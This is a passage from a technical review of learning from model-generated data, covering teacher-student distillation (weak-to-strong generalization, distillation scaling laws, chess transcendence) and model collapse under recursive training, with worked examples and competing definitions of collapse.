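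A student trained on all three teachers' answers learns the average of their probabilities. When two teachers answer yes and one answers no, it gives "yes" a probability of two-thirds. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, like its teachers. To benefit from the vote, it has to pick the most likely answer or sample at a low temperature, which has nearly the same effect. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this in general. When every teacher is equally likely to answer any given question, a student that reproduces the average probabilities perfectly cannot beat the best teacher. The student can beat the best teacher at a low enough temperature if its most likely answers are better than that teacher's.

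The gain can be large when the teachers are accurate on different subjects. Suppose two teachers answer questions with four options. One always answers correctly in half of the subjects, the other does so in the remaining half, and each picks at random elsewhere, so each scores 62.5%. On every question, the average of their probabilities is 62.5% for the right answer and 12.5% for each wrong one, so a student that learns this average and picks the most likely answer scores 100%.

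Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data was the text of the games, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At the normal temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on.

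Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games played by the weakest players' model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

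The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The stronger players share mistakes that a vote cannot remove. The data is consistent with this, since players' choices in the same position varied less in the stronger groups. But the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames, and three rating groups are too few to establish the pattern.

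They also report that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at low temperatures, but this doesn't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

When the teacher is a model, the developer can lower its temperature directly or have several models vote, without training a student. The student is then useful mainly because it takes less compute to run. Developers don't have these options with human players, so chess is a particularly good case for the student.

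### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also start out with more capacity or knowledge than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate how well it could perform.

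Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. EleutherAI, a research group, points out in a post on the same procedure that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its flaws, recovers none of the gap.

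| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or inference | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little or no improvement |

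The students beat their teachers in almost every test, although they usually remained well below the ceiling. Simple changes could improve the results, but none worked in every setting. On the language tasks, the researchers added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. In chess, results improved when training went from the smallest model to the largest in several steps, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one.

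Pretraining, the other source in the inequality, explains much of this. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as they did after fine-tuning. So the models could already do these tasks, and the weak labels mainly served to specify which one. The researchers caution that the pretraining text came from people who can do these tasks, so future systems might be harder to teach this way on tasks that no person can do.

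Too much training on weak labels can undo the gain. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the chatbot-reply task rose and then fell. The fall began before the student had finished one pass over the data, so it was learning the teacher's mistakes in general rather than memorizing particular examples. Stopping training at the best point would have increased the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

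The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time because the two know different things. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of the questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the student knows only things that the teacher also knows, that figure is 70%. The paper tests this idea on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) cites it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the student and teacher complement each other, not only on the teacher's accuracy.

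A developer can also remove labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses a teacher's internal activity to predict whether the teacher's label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels that the network scores highest. In the experiments, one teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and its students had up to 14 billion. The network has to learn from examples with known answers, so this method, like the other ways of checking synthetic data, adds outside information.

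### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai work out exactly when a student beats its teacher in a simple case. The student combines a fixed set of features by least squares, and it has unlimited inputs labeled by the teacher. It can reproduce only the part of the teacher's error that its features can express, and the rest drops out. Writing *A* for the error that the student would have with perfect labels, the squared errors are

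$$\text{teacher} = E_{\text{kept}} + E_{\text{dropped}}, \qquad \text{student} = A + E_{\text{kept}}$$

A student beats its teacher when the part of the teacher's error it drops is larger than *A*, the error it adds. Suppose *A* is 2 and the teacher's error of 5 consists of a part of 4 and a part of 1. If the student drops the larger part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it drops the smaller part instead, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is higher than the teacher's, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both cases.

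The more accurate of two teachers can therefore be the worse choice. If one teacher has an error of 2 and the student keeps all of it, while the other has an error of 10 and the student keeps only 0.1, the second is much better for this student. A developer needs some real labels to find this out, because the teachers' outputs alone are not enough. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but training on the same teacher's labels gives a student whose error is 1 higher than the teacher's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

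In this theory, the best student has features that can represent the truth well but the teacher's mistakes poorly. A large pretrained model may have such features. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But training changed these students' features, whereas the theory assumes that features stay fixed.

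Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also tie the size of the gain to how much the student disagrees with its teacher. They conclude that a gain is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over plausible versions of the teacher, and that a larger student can make this easier. This links the advantage of a large student to the canceling of errors.

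A student can beat its teacher without any advantage in size or knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression in which the teacher and student have the same number of coefficients and the same training method. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels new inputs for the student. If there are at least as many labeled inputs as coefficients, the student can recover the teacher's coefficients exactly, so it does no better than the teacher. With fewer inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and training selects the set with the smallest norm. This discards some of the signal and some of the noise that the teacher learned, and the student beats the teacher if it discards more noise than signal.

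The best number of labels depends on the noise and on how unequally the inputs vary in different directions. Sometimes any number below the number of coefficients gives an improvement. In other cases the number has to fall within a certain range, or in either of two separate ranges. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the teacher, the filtering comes from whichever the student has fewer of, labels or features. If it has fewer features, additional labels help instead of harming.

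Stopping training early can also filter out some of the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple linear image network that teaches a nonlinear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues observed the same rise and fall, and in each of these cases the student does better when it doesn't imitate the teacher perfectly.

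### When the student is better at part of the task

A small student may do better than a large teacher on some inputs, such as questions of a type that its training emphasized. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides all inputs into a student-favored set, where the student's error is no higher than the teacher's, and a teacher-favored set, where it is higher. The student outperforms the teacher overall if its advantage on the first set outweighs its deficit on the second. For example, if its error rate is 5 percentage points lower on 40% of the inputs and 3 points higher on the other 60%, its overall error rate is 0.2 points lower.

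So far this is only arithmetic. The theorem replaces the deficit with an upper limit on how large it can be:

$$R_{\text{SF}}(\text{teacher}) - R_{\text{SF}}(\text{student}) \;\ge\; O\!\left(\frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}\right) + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the student's advantage on the student-favored set. On the right, *C* measures the student's complexity, *n* is the number of training examples from the teacher-favored set, and α describes how fast the student learns from them. The last term, ε, is the deficit that would remain even with unlimited examples, because the student is too small to match the teacher on that set. If the inequality holds, the student at least matches its teacher.

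This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a student's actual deficit may be well below the limit. The "if and only if" in the paper's introduction is true of the actual deficit but not of the limit. The *O* notation also leaves out an unknown constant, so a developer cannot check the condition by putting in numbers. The condition is more useful as a guide to where the teacher's influence should be strong.

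Feng and colleagues use it to set a separate weight for each training example. They fine-tune the teacher and the student on the same real data and measure the loss of each on every example, *L*ₜ for the teacher and *L*ₛ for the student. The weight on imitating the teacher simplifies to

$$\frac{L_s}{L_s + L_t}$$

and the correct answer gets the remaining weight. If the student's loss is three times the teacher's, imitation gets 75% of the weight. In a toy experiment, a student trained this way scored 97.5, compared with 88.8 for its teacher. In larger tests on question answering, text classification and finding names in text, students beat their fine-tuned teachers on several tasks. But the researchers compare the two models on examples that both have already trained on. A student that has memorized an example may look better than it is and get too little help from the teacher.

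### Can a teacher be too good?

In 2019 Cho and Hariharan reported that distillation can fail when the teacher is much more capable than the student, and that ending the teacher's training early reduces the problem. In 2020 Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed instead training a model of intermediate size on the teacher's outputs and having that model teach the student. Burns and colleagues also used intermediate models, but to go from small chess models to large ones in steps.

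*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) studied this "capacity gap" in language models at a much larger scale. Its teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. At each position in a real document, the student was trained to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token, and the actual next token was not used as a target. Teacher and student trained on different parts of the dataset.

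The researchers varied the sizes and training lengths of the students while holding the teachers fixed, and then did the reverse. They found that the teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's validation loss, *L*ₜ. A small teacher trained for a long time was as good as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss. The student's loss *L*ₛ followed the formula

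$$L_s = L_t + g\,\left(a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the student and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor *g* depends on the teacher's loss, both by itself and relative to what the student could achieve alone:

$$g = L_t^{-c}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_t}{k\,\tilde L_s}\right)^{r}\right)^{-s}$$

Here *L̃*ₛ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the data.

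The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty falls if the student is larger or trains longer. A better teacher has a lower loss but increases the penalty, because its predictions are harder for the student to match. Past a certain point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse. That point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could achieve on its own, so it reflects a gap in learning ability and not just in size.

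A small example based on their theoretical analysis shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is a sum of 16 patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the student can represent only the first four. The teacher can represent more, but the squares of its weights can add up to at most 4. A teacher with four patterns gives each its correct weight and misses the other 12, for a squared error of 12. A teacher with all 16 has to halve every weight, which leaves an error of 0.25 on each pattern, or 4 in total. The second teacher is much more accurate, but its student does worse because the teacher halved the four weights the student can copy in order to fit 12 patterns the student can't represent. The student's error is 1 on the four patterns it copies and 12 on the rest, or 13 in total, compared with 12 for the first teacher's student.

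The formula fits the measurements to within about 1%, but it always predicts that the student will do worse than its teacher, because every term in it is positive. Busbridge and colleagues, however, measured larger students that beat smaller teachers. Given how well the formula fits, the margins were probably around 1% of the loss or less.

These students beat their teachers only with a limited amount of training. As the number of tokens grew, the student's loss fell below the teacher's and then rose again until the two nearly matched. A student large enough to represent everything its teacher does will eventually reproduce the teacher if it trains on enough of the teacher's predictions. Zeinalpour and Najafi take this as evidence from language models for their intermediate range. The argument that the student will eventually reproduce its teacher depends on the student learning only from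 the teacher. If the objective also includes real tokens, perfect imitation is no longer the best solution, and the student's loss need not end up at the teacher's.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to synthetic text. Busbridge and colleagues did not test students trained on teacher-written text, and say only that they expect the broader findings to carry over. Kim and colleagues found that two same-size teachers with different losses produced equally good students, which the formula would not predict. Kang and colleagues found that the gains from larger generators also level off for rephrased text, but the cause may be quite different when a generator rewrites existing pages.

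### When distillation beats ordinary training

A student that beats its teacher may still be worse than one trained on real data. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training of the same student. Distillation from a good teacher gave a lower loss with a modest number of training tokens, but ordinary training always caught up when given enough tokens, and for most teachers it then did better. Larger students needed more computing power before ordinary training caught up.

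Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on how much computation the teacher requires. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training it, so even if the teacher already exists, running one three times the student's size over the student's training text takes about as much computation as training the student. If the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, Busbridge and colleagues find that ordinary training is always at least as good for the same total computation. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching a whole family of models, and the student's training budget isn't too large.

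This comparison assumes that the developer has enough real text to use the whole budget for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues did not have that much text. The advice to skip the teacher applies when computation is limited and real text is plentiful.

### Closer imitation is not always better

Students can benefit from copying their teachers imperfectly, so a developer should not judge a student by how closely it matches its teacher. Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that distillation often improves a student's accuracy on new data while leaving large differences between its predictions and the teacher's, even when the student has enough capacity to match them. Closer agreement with the teacher did not always make the student more accurate. If a student the same size as its teacher matched it perfectly, it would be no more accurate than the teacher.

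How the student imitates the teacher also affects how reliable its probabilities are. In one test, Busbridge and colleagues trained students with 198 million parameters either on the teacher's full probabilities or only on its most likely token. Students trained on the full probabilities were well calibrated: when they gave a token a probability of 70%, it was correct about 70% of the time. Students trained on the most likely token were overconfident, and increasing the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens made them more overconfident. Synthetic text sampled at a very low temperature probably has a similar effect. Low temperatures helped the chess models choose good moves, but the researchers lowered the temperature only after training, so the models still had realistic probabilities for the other moves.

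A student can also succeed completely at imitating its teacher and still fail at the real task. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyze a task that depends on three hidden factors, one of which the teacher cannot detect. The stronger this factor is, the larger the student's error on the real task, and the error grows faster when the task is more complex. But they prove that the factor's strength has no effect on how well the student learns to imitate the teacher, so a developer who measured only the imitation error would not notice the problem.

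Hara and Hino suggest diagnosing a failure by comparing the student's error in imitating the teacher with its error on the real task. If the student imitates the teacher badly, the student may be too small. If it imitates the teacher well but does badly on the real task, the teacher is missing something, and a larger student or more synthetic data will not help. Earlier work they cite found that a student can do better than an imperfect teacher when the teacher's errors are random, because the student can average them out. Averaging cannot recover a factor that never appears in the teacher's answers, so the student has to learn it from real data or some other source.

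## How errors build up when each model trains on the last one's output

When each student becomes the next teacher, it passes on its own mistakes along with the ones it inherited. This is clearest in the replace workflow, where a developer trains a first model on real data, has it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and sets the real data aside. A second model trains only on the synthetic dataset and generates another, a third model trains on that, and so on. By the data processing inequality, later generations can't recover information about the real data that an earlier one lost.

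### Three kinds of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of error that can add up from one model to the next.

The main source of error is sampling. Every dataset is finite, so by chance it contains too many examples of some kinds and too few of others. This sampling error would disappear if each model could generate an unlimited amount of data.

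Limited capacity causes errors even with unlimited data. Suppose the real data forms two separate clusters, but the model can represent only a single bell curve. The best fit puts a lot of probability in the empty space between the clusters. Without other errors, however, only the first model introduces this error, because its output is a single bell curve that the second model can fit perfectly.

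The third kind of error comes from imperfect training. Even with enough data and capacity, a model can miss the right solution because the training method favors others. If the method errs in the same direction every generation, the errors compound. For example, underestimating a quantity by 2% in each generation leaves about 82% of it after ten generations.

The three sources of error also interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more flexible model can follow the true pattern more closely but also copy more of the noise.

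### How a rare word disappears

Sampling error alone is enough to destroy information. Suppose a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each model generates 1,000 words. The next model simply counts them and uses the frequencies as its probabilities. The chance that the word is missing from the first synthetic dataset is

$$(1-p)^M = 0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

where *p* is the word's probability and *M* is the number of words drawn. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can ever produce it.

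If the word appears once, it is just as likely to disappear in the next round. If it appears three times, it is then three times as common and less likely to disappear over the next few rounds. The table extends the calculation to ten rounds and to more common words.

| Frequency in real text | Missing from the first synthetic dataset | Missing from the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% |
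| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 18% |

Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this is the same process as genetic drift, in which rare gene variants die out of a small population by chance. The process has no bias against rare words, so the word's frequency, averaged over many runs, stays at 1 in 1,000. The word survives ten rounds in 16% of runs, and in those it is on average about six times as common as in the real text, which balances the runs where it has vanished.

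If the chain continues long enough, only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare content, from late collapse, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Late collapse can come many rounds after early collapse. In this example, a word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is more likely than not to be gone after two rounds, but it can take around 2,000 rounds before only one word remains.

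Unlike a model that only counts words, a real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a word missing from the training text can still reappear. But developers often have models ignore the least likely tokens when they generate text, which sets those tokens' probabilities to zero.

### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose each model is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) fitted to 100 samples from the previous model's curve. The standard method, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is slightly too low on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. Each refit keeps on average 99% of the variance, so after *t* rounds with *n* samples each

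$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, this leaves 37% of the original variance after 100 rounds.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the average, so one might expect it to solve the problem. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99%. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few grow a lot and keep the average up. These are the approximate results after 100 rounds:

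| Method | Average variance kept over many runs | Variance kept in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (divide by *n*) | 37% | 13% |
| Unbiased estimate (divide by *n* − 1) | 100% | 36% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single chain of models, because developers can't afford to run many chains and average the results.

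The center of the curve also drifts. With the unbiased estimate, its expected squared distance from the original mean grows by σ²/*n* per round, without limit. With maximum likelihood, the center moves less each round because the curve narrows, and the expected squared distance never exceeds σ². The unbiased estimate therefore produces the larger average error in the long run, because a few runs drift very far from the original mean.

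Losing 63% of the variance takes about as many rounds as there are samples, so sampling error reduces overall variety slowly when the dataset is large. Biased estimates speed up the loss, as *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) shows for several other distributions. Even in a large dataset, sampling error can quickly remove the rarest items, since some items always appear only once.

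### Language models fine-tuned on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the replace workflow on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. To make the next training set, they split the original text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. They repeated this for several generations and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

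In one version, each generation trained for five epochs, and only the first used original data. Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. (The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real text and doesn't explain why this differs from the 20, so the two numbers may come from different settings.) In the other version, each generation trained for ten epochs on data that included a random 10% of the original examples. The paper describes the resulting damage as minor.

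The increase from 20 to 28 is substantial, but 28 is still far better than the 115 the models started from. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and they also began to produce some text that it would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

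Repetition like this is common in small language models, so the researchers tried penalizing it. The penalty made the models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original experiment.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the decline came from sampling error. The models generated text with beam search, which discards rare content even when a model has learned it perfectly. Other features of the experiment counteracted the decline. The prompts came from real articles and each generation started from a pretrained model, so the chain did not rely entirely on earlier models' output. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes a similar loop in which every model trained from scratch, and diversity also fell there, in chains of up to 50 generations.

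### Faces and digits

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied image models and measured the effect of narrow sampling separately. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, named after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. The researchers trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each later model from scratch on images from the one before. They ran the same kind of chain on handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

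Precision measured how realistic the generated images were, and recall measured how much of the variety in the real images they covered. When the models sampled faithfully from what they had learned, both measures fell over five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, because each model learned the previous model's flaw as if it were part of a face. By the tenth generation, the generated digits were illegible and their ten clusters had merged into one.

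Developers rarely sample so faithfully. Image generators usually have a setting that keeps them close to their most typical outputs, which makes the pictures look better but vary less. With this setting on, precision improved, but recall fell even faster. In one chain, the digits stayed perfectly readable, but by the end each digit had essentially one version.

If each model fits a bell curve to its training data but generates samples with only 70% of the variance it learned, then on average 17% of the original variance remains after five rounds. Larger samples do not prevent this loss, because it comes from how the models generate data and not from chance. For a developer with a very large dataset, sampling settings are therefore a bigger concern than sampling error.

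Someone who checked only whether each image looked real would have thought the second chain was improving. Xie and Hu list better warning signs for text: fewer distinct phrases, higher probabilities for the most frequent tokens, and falling accuracy on rare topics.

Alemohammad and colleagues describe their fully synthetic chain as a worst case. In their chains that included real data, adding enough fresh real images in every generation prevented the decline.

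### More data with the tail missing

A shortage of rare content also changes how much a developer gains from more data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this effect in a setup much like that of Wang and colleagues. The item at rank *i* again has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−β), and a model learns only the items that appear in its training data.

Even a model that samples faithfully cuts off the tail. If it has trained on *T*₀ examples, it has probably never seen items with frequencies well below 1/*T*₀. So it knows roughly the *T*₀^(1/β) most common items. A student that trains on *T* of its outputs can learn those items but no others. After *n* generations, leaving out constants, the paper gives the error as

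$$E \approx T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1-\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Only the first term shrinks as the last student gets more synthetic data. For example, if β = 1.5, then *c* = 1/3. If five earlier generations each train on a million examples, a final student with a million synthetic examples has an error of 0.06. With a billion synthetic examples, its error is still 0.051, whereas a billion real examples would reduce it to 0.001.

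The formula probably exaggerates how fast the error grows with *n*. When all the datasets are the same size, it implies that the error after ten generations is 11 times the error from training on real data. But applying the rare word's survival calculation to every rank gives a factor of only about 1.9. Most items rare enough to disappear do so in the first few generations, and those that survive tend to have become more common. The plateau doesn't depend on how fast the error grows with *n*.

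Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model trained on real examples learns new divisors in sudden bursts, and the researchers treat each burst as a separate skill. Models trained only on another model's answers never learned some of these skills.

They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model saw the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the last 32, and the next model trained on those 32. The first synthetic dataset was still useful, but adding more of it helped less than adding more real text would have. The second was much less useful. Adding 2% of original text greatly reduced the damage.

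As in the OPT experiment, the decline had more than one cause. The models generated text at a temperature of 0.9 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. If a single distribution lost its least likely 10% in each round, about 35% of the original would remain after ten rounds, however large the datasets. The experiment therefore shows what happens under common settings, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the same decline would occur if the models sampled from their unmodified distributions.

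### Predicting what disappears first

Rarity is the best general guide to what disappears, but it matters whether one counts words or phrases. Riis studies models that choose each word from counts of short phrases and finds that unusual phrases disappear before the words in them. Suppose a word appears 12 times in a dataset of 120,000 words, including once in a particular three-word phrase. A new dataset of the same size will almost certainly contain the word, but it has a 37% chance of missing the phrase.

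When a phrase is missing, these models fall back on shorter ones, so the text stays fluent but becomes more generic. Riis shows this with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that processes three words at a time, over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. A vocabulary count would miss much of the loss because the individual words often still appear.

A category's share of the output can also stay steady while its content changes. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained small image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. Each generation trained on 128 images, 72 new real ones and 56 generated by the previous model. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags, the half the classifier was surest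 about, had fallen to 57% of their proper share.

The researchers had caused much of this by adding noise to the synthetic images before reusing them. Without the noise, the typical bags kept 82% of their share. The noise turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier took for bags, and turned typical bags into odd ones. These two changes masked each other in the total count. The most recognizable examples of a minority class disappeared here, whereas in the usual picture of collapse the unusual examples go first.

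To predict such losses without running many long chains, Zhang and colleagues trained models for one generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measured their output. They then used the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples to calculate what would happen over six rounds. For the chain with added noise, they forecast a 34.6% chance that typical bags would fall below half their proper share. This happened in 35.4% of 192 test chains. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model copies the proportions in its training data, gave 21%.

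The method also worked for nine of ten types of model on simple two-dimensional data, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points, because that model's behavior kept changing from one generation to the next. A developer would need to check for such drift before trusting a forecast based on one generation. The method would also be much harder to apply to a web-scale text dataset than to 128 images, because nobody has a list of all the rare things that might disappear from the text.

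### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

The experiments so far found quite different kinds of damage, all of which researchers call model collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of the term in 28 earlier publications. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition. The table applies the eight definitions to the examples and experiments above.

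| What counts as collapse | Results that meet the definition |
|---|---|
| Average loss rises catastrophically | Perhaps the illegible digits, but not the OPT models |
| Average loss rises at all | The OPT models, and the faces and digits |
| Average loss grows without limit | The bell curve with unbiased estimates, but not with maximum likelihood |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | Both bell curves, and the digits with narrow sampling |
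| More data helps less than it used to | The theory and the Llama 2 experiment in *A Tale of Tails* |
| Whole groups vanish or blur together | The digits with faithful sampling, whose ten clusters merged |
| Rare content disappears | The rare word, and the missing items in *A Tale of Tails* |
| Content appears that real data would not contain | The jackrabbits, and the cross-hatched faces |

Schaeffer and colleagues show how easily different definitions of collapse can lead to false disagreements. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original face images and added synthetic ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They counted this as collapse because the images had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted the same curve as evidence against collapse because it stopped rising.

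Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who define collapse as the loss of rare content followed by convergence to something unlike the original. Under the bell-curve theorem, however, average error also grows without limit, because the center drifts rather than because variety is lost. In the OPT experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues note, perplexity rose, fell somewhat, and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that the experiment meets only the definition about new, unrealistic content. This seems too strict, because the generated text also shifted toward what was most probable under the first model, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing.

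Their main objection is that the most alarming results come from the replace workflow, in which each new model trains only on the last one's output, and that no leading developer works this way. Old and new real text stays available alongside the synthetic text, and under those conditions average loss need not grow without limit. They also expect training datasets to keep growing and filters to keep improving, although the share of real text will probably fall.

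They argue that even with full replacement, total collapse would take too long to matter. They estimate that the number of generations before only one outcome is left is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. This estimate is too high for very varied data, because a standard result in population genetics limits the average number of generations to about twice the number of samples. But they estimate that there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text, so even this limit is around two quadrillion generations.

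That argument covers sampling error and only the last stage of collapse. Narrow sampling removed most of the variety in a few rounds, and rare items can disappear in the first round. A huge dataset also doesn't protect small groups within it. If 0.1% of a million documents are in a particular language, that is only 1,000 documents, and a fact that appears in only one of them has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation's million.

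Such damage would barely change the average loss. If a model's loss on that language doubled from 3.5 to 7, the model would become almost useless to the language's speakers, but its average loss over all text would rise by only 0.0035. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments, repeated runs of the same model differed by more than that.

Another position paper, *Position* (2026), makes this case for communities with little text online. Generated text can more easily exceed their real text, and because collecting more real text is expensive, they may have to rely on synthetic text. Schaeffer and colleagues do not really disagree. They reject the prediction that future models will become useless, but they expect models to lose some rare content and say that nobody knows how much. They add that the reassuring results about keeping old data concern average loss, and that, to their knowledge, no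 one had yet connected the other definitions of model collapse to how data accumulates.

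## How real data limits the build-up of errors

Developers can stop random errors from building up by keeping the original real data and adding each generation's output to it. This works even though the share of real data keeps shrinking, from half of the second model's training data to 1% of the hundredth's. But this method doesn't stop every kind of error, and a model whose error has leveled off can still be much worse than one trained on more real data.

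### Why the error levels off

Suppose again that a researcher estimates an average from *n* real measurements with noise variance σ². The expected squared error is σ²/*n*. The researcher now generates *n* synthetic measurements centered on this estimate, with the same noise variance, adds them to the dataset and takes a new average. Half of the data is new, so the estimate moves by half of the chance error in the new batch. The next batch makes up a third of the data, so only a third of its chance error gets through. Squaring these fractions gives the expected squared error of the *t*-th estimate:

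$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of generations. Under replacement, each new batch is the entire dataset, so all of its chance error passes to the next model and the total grows to *t*σ²/*n*.

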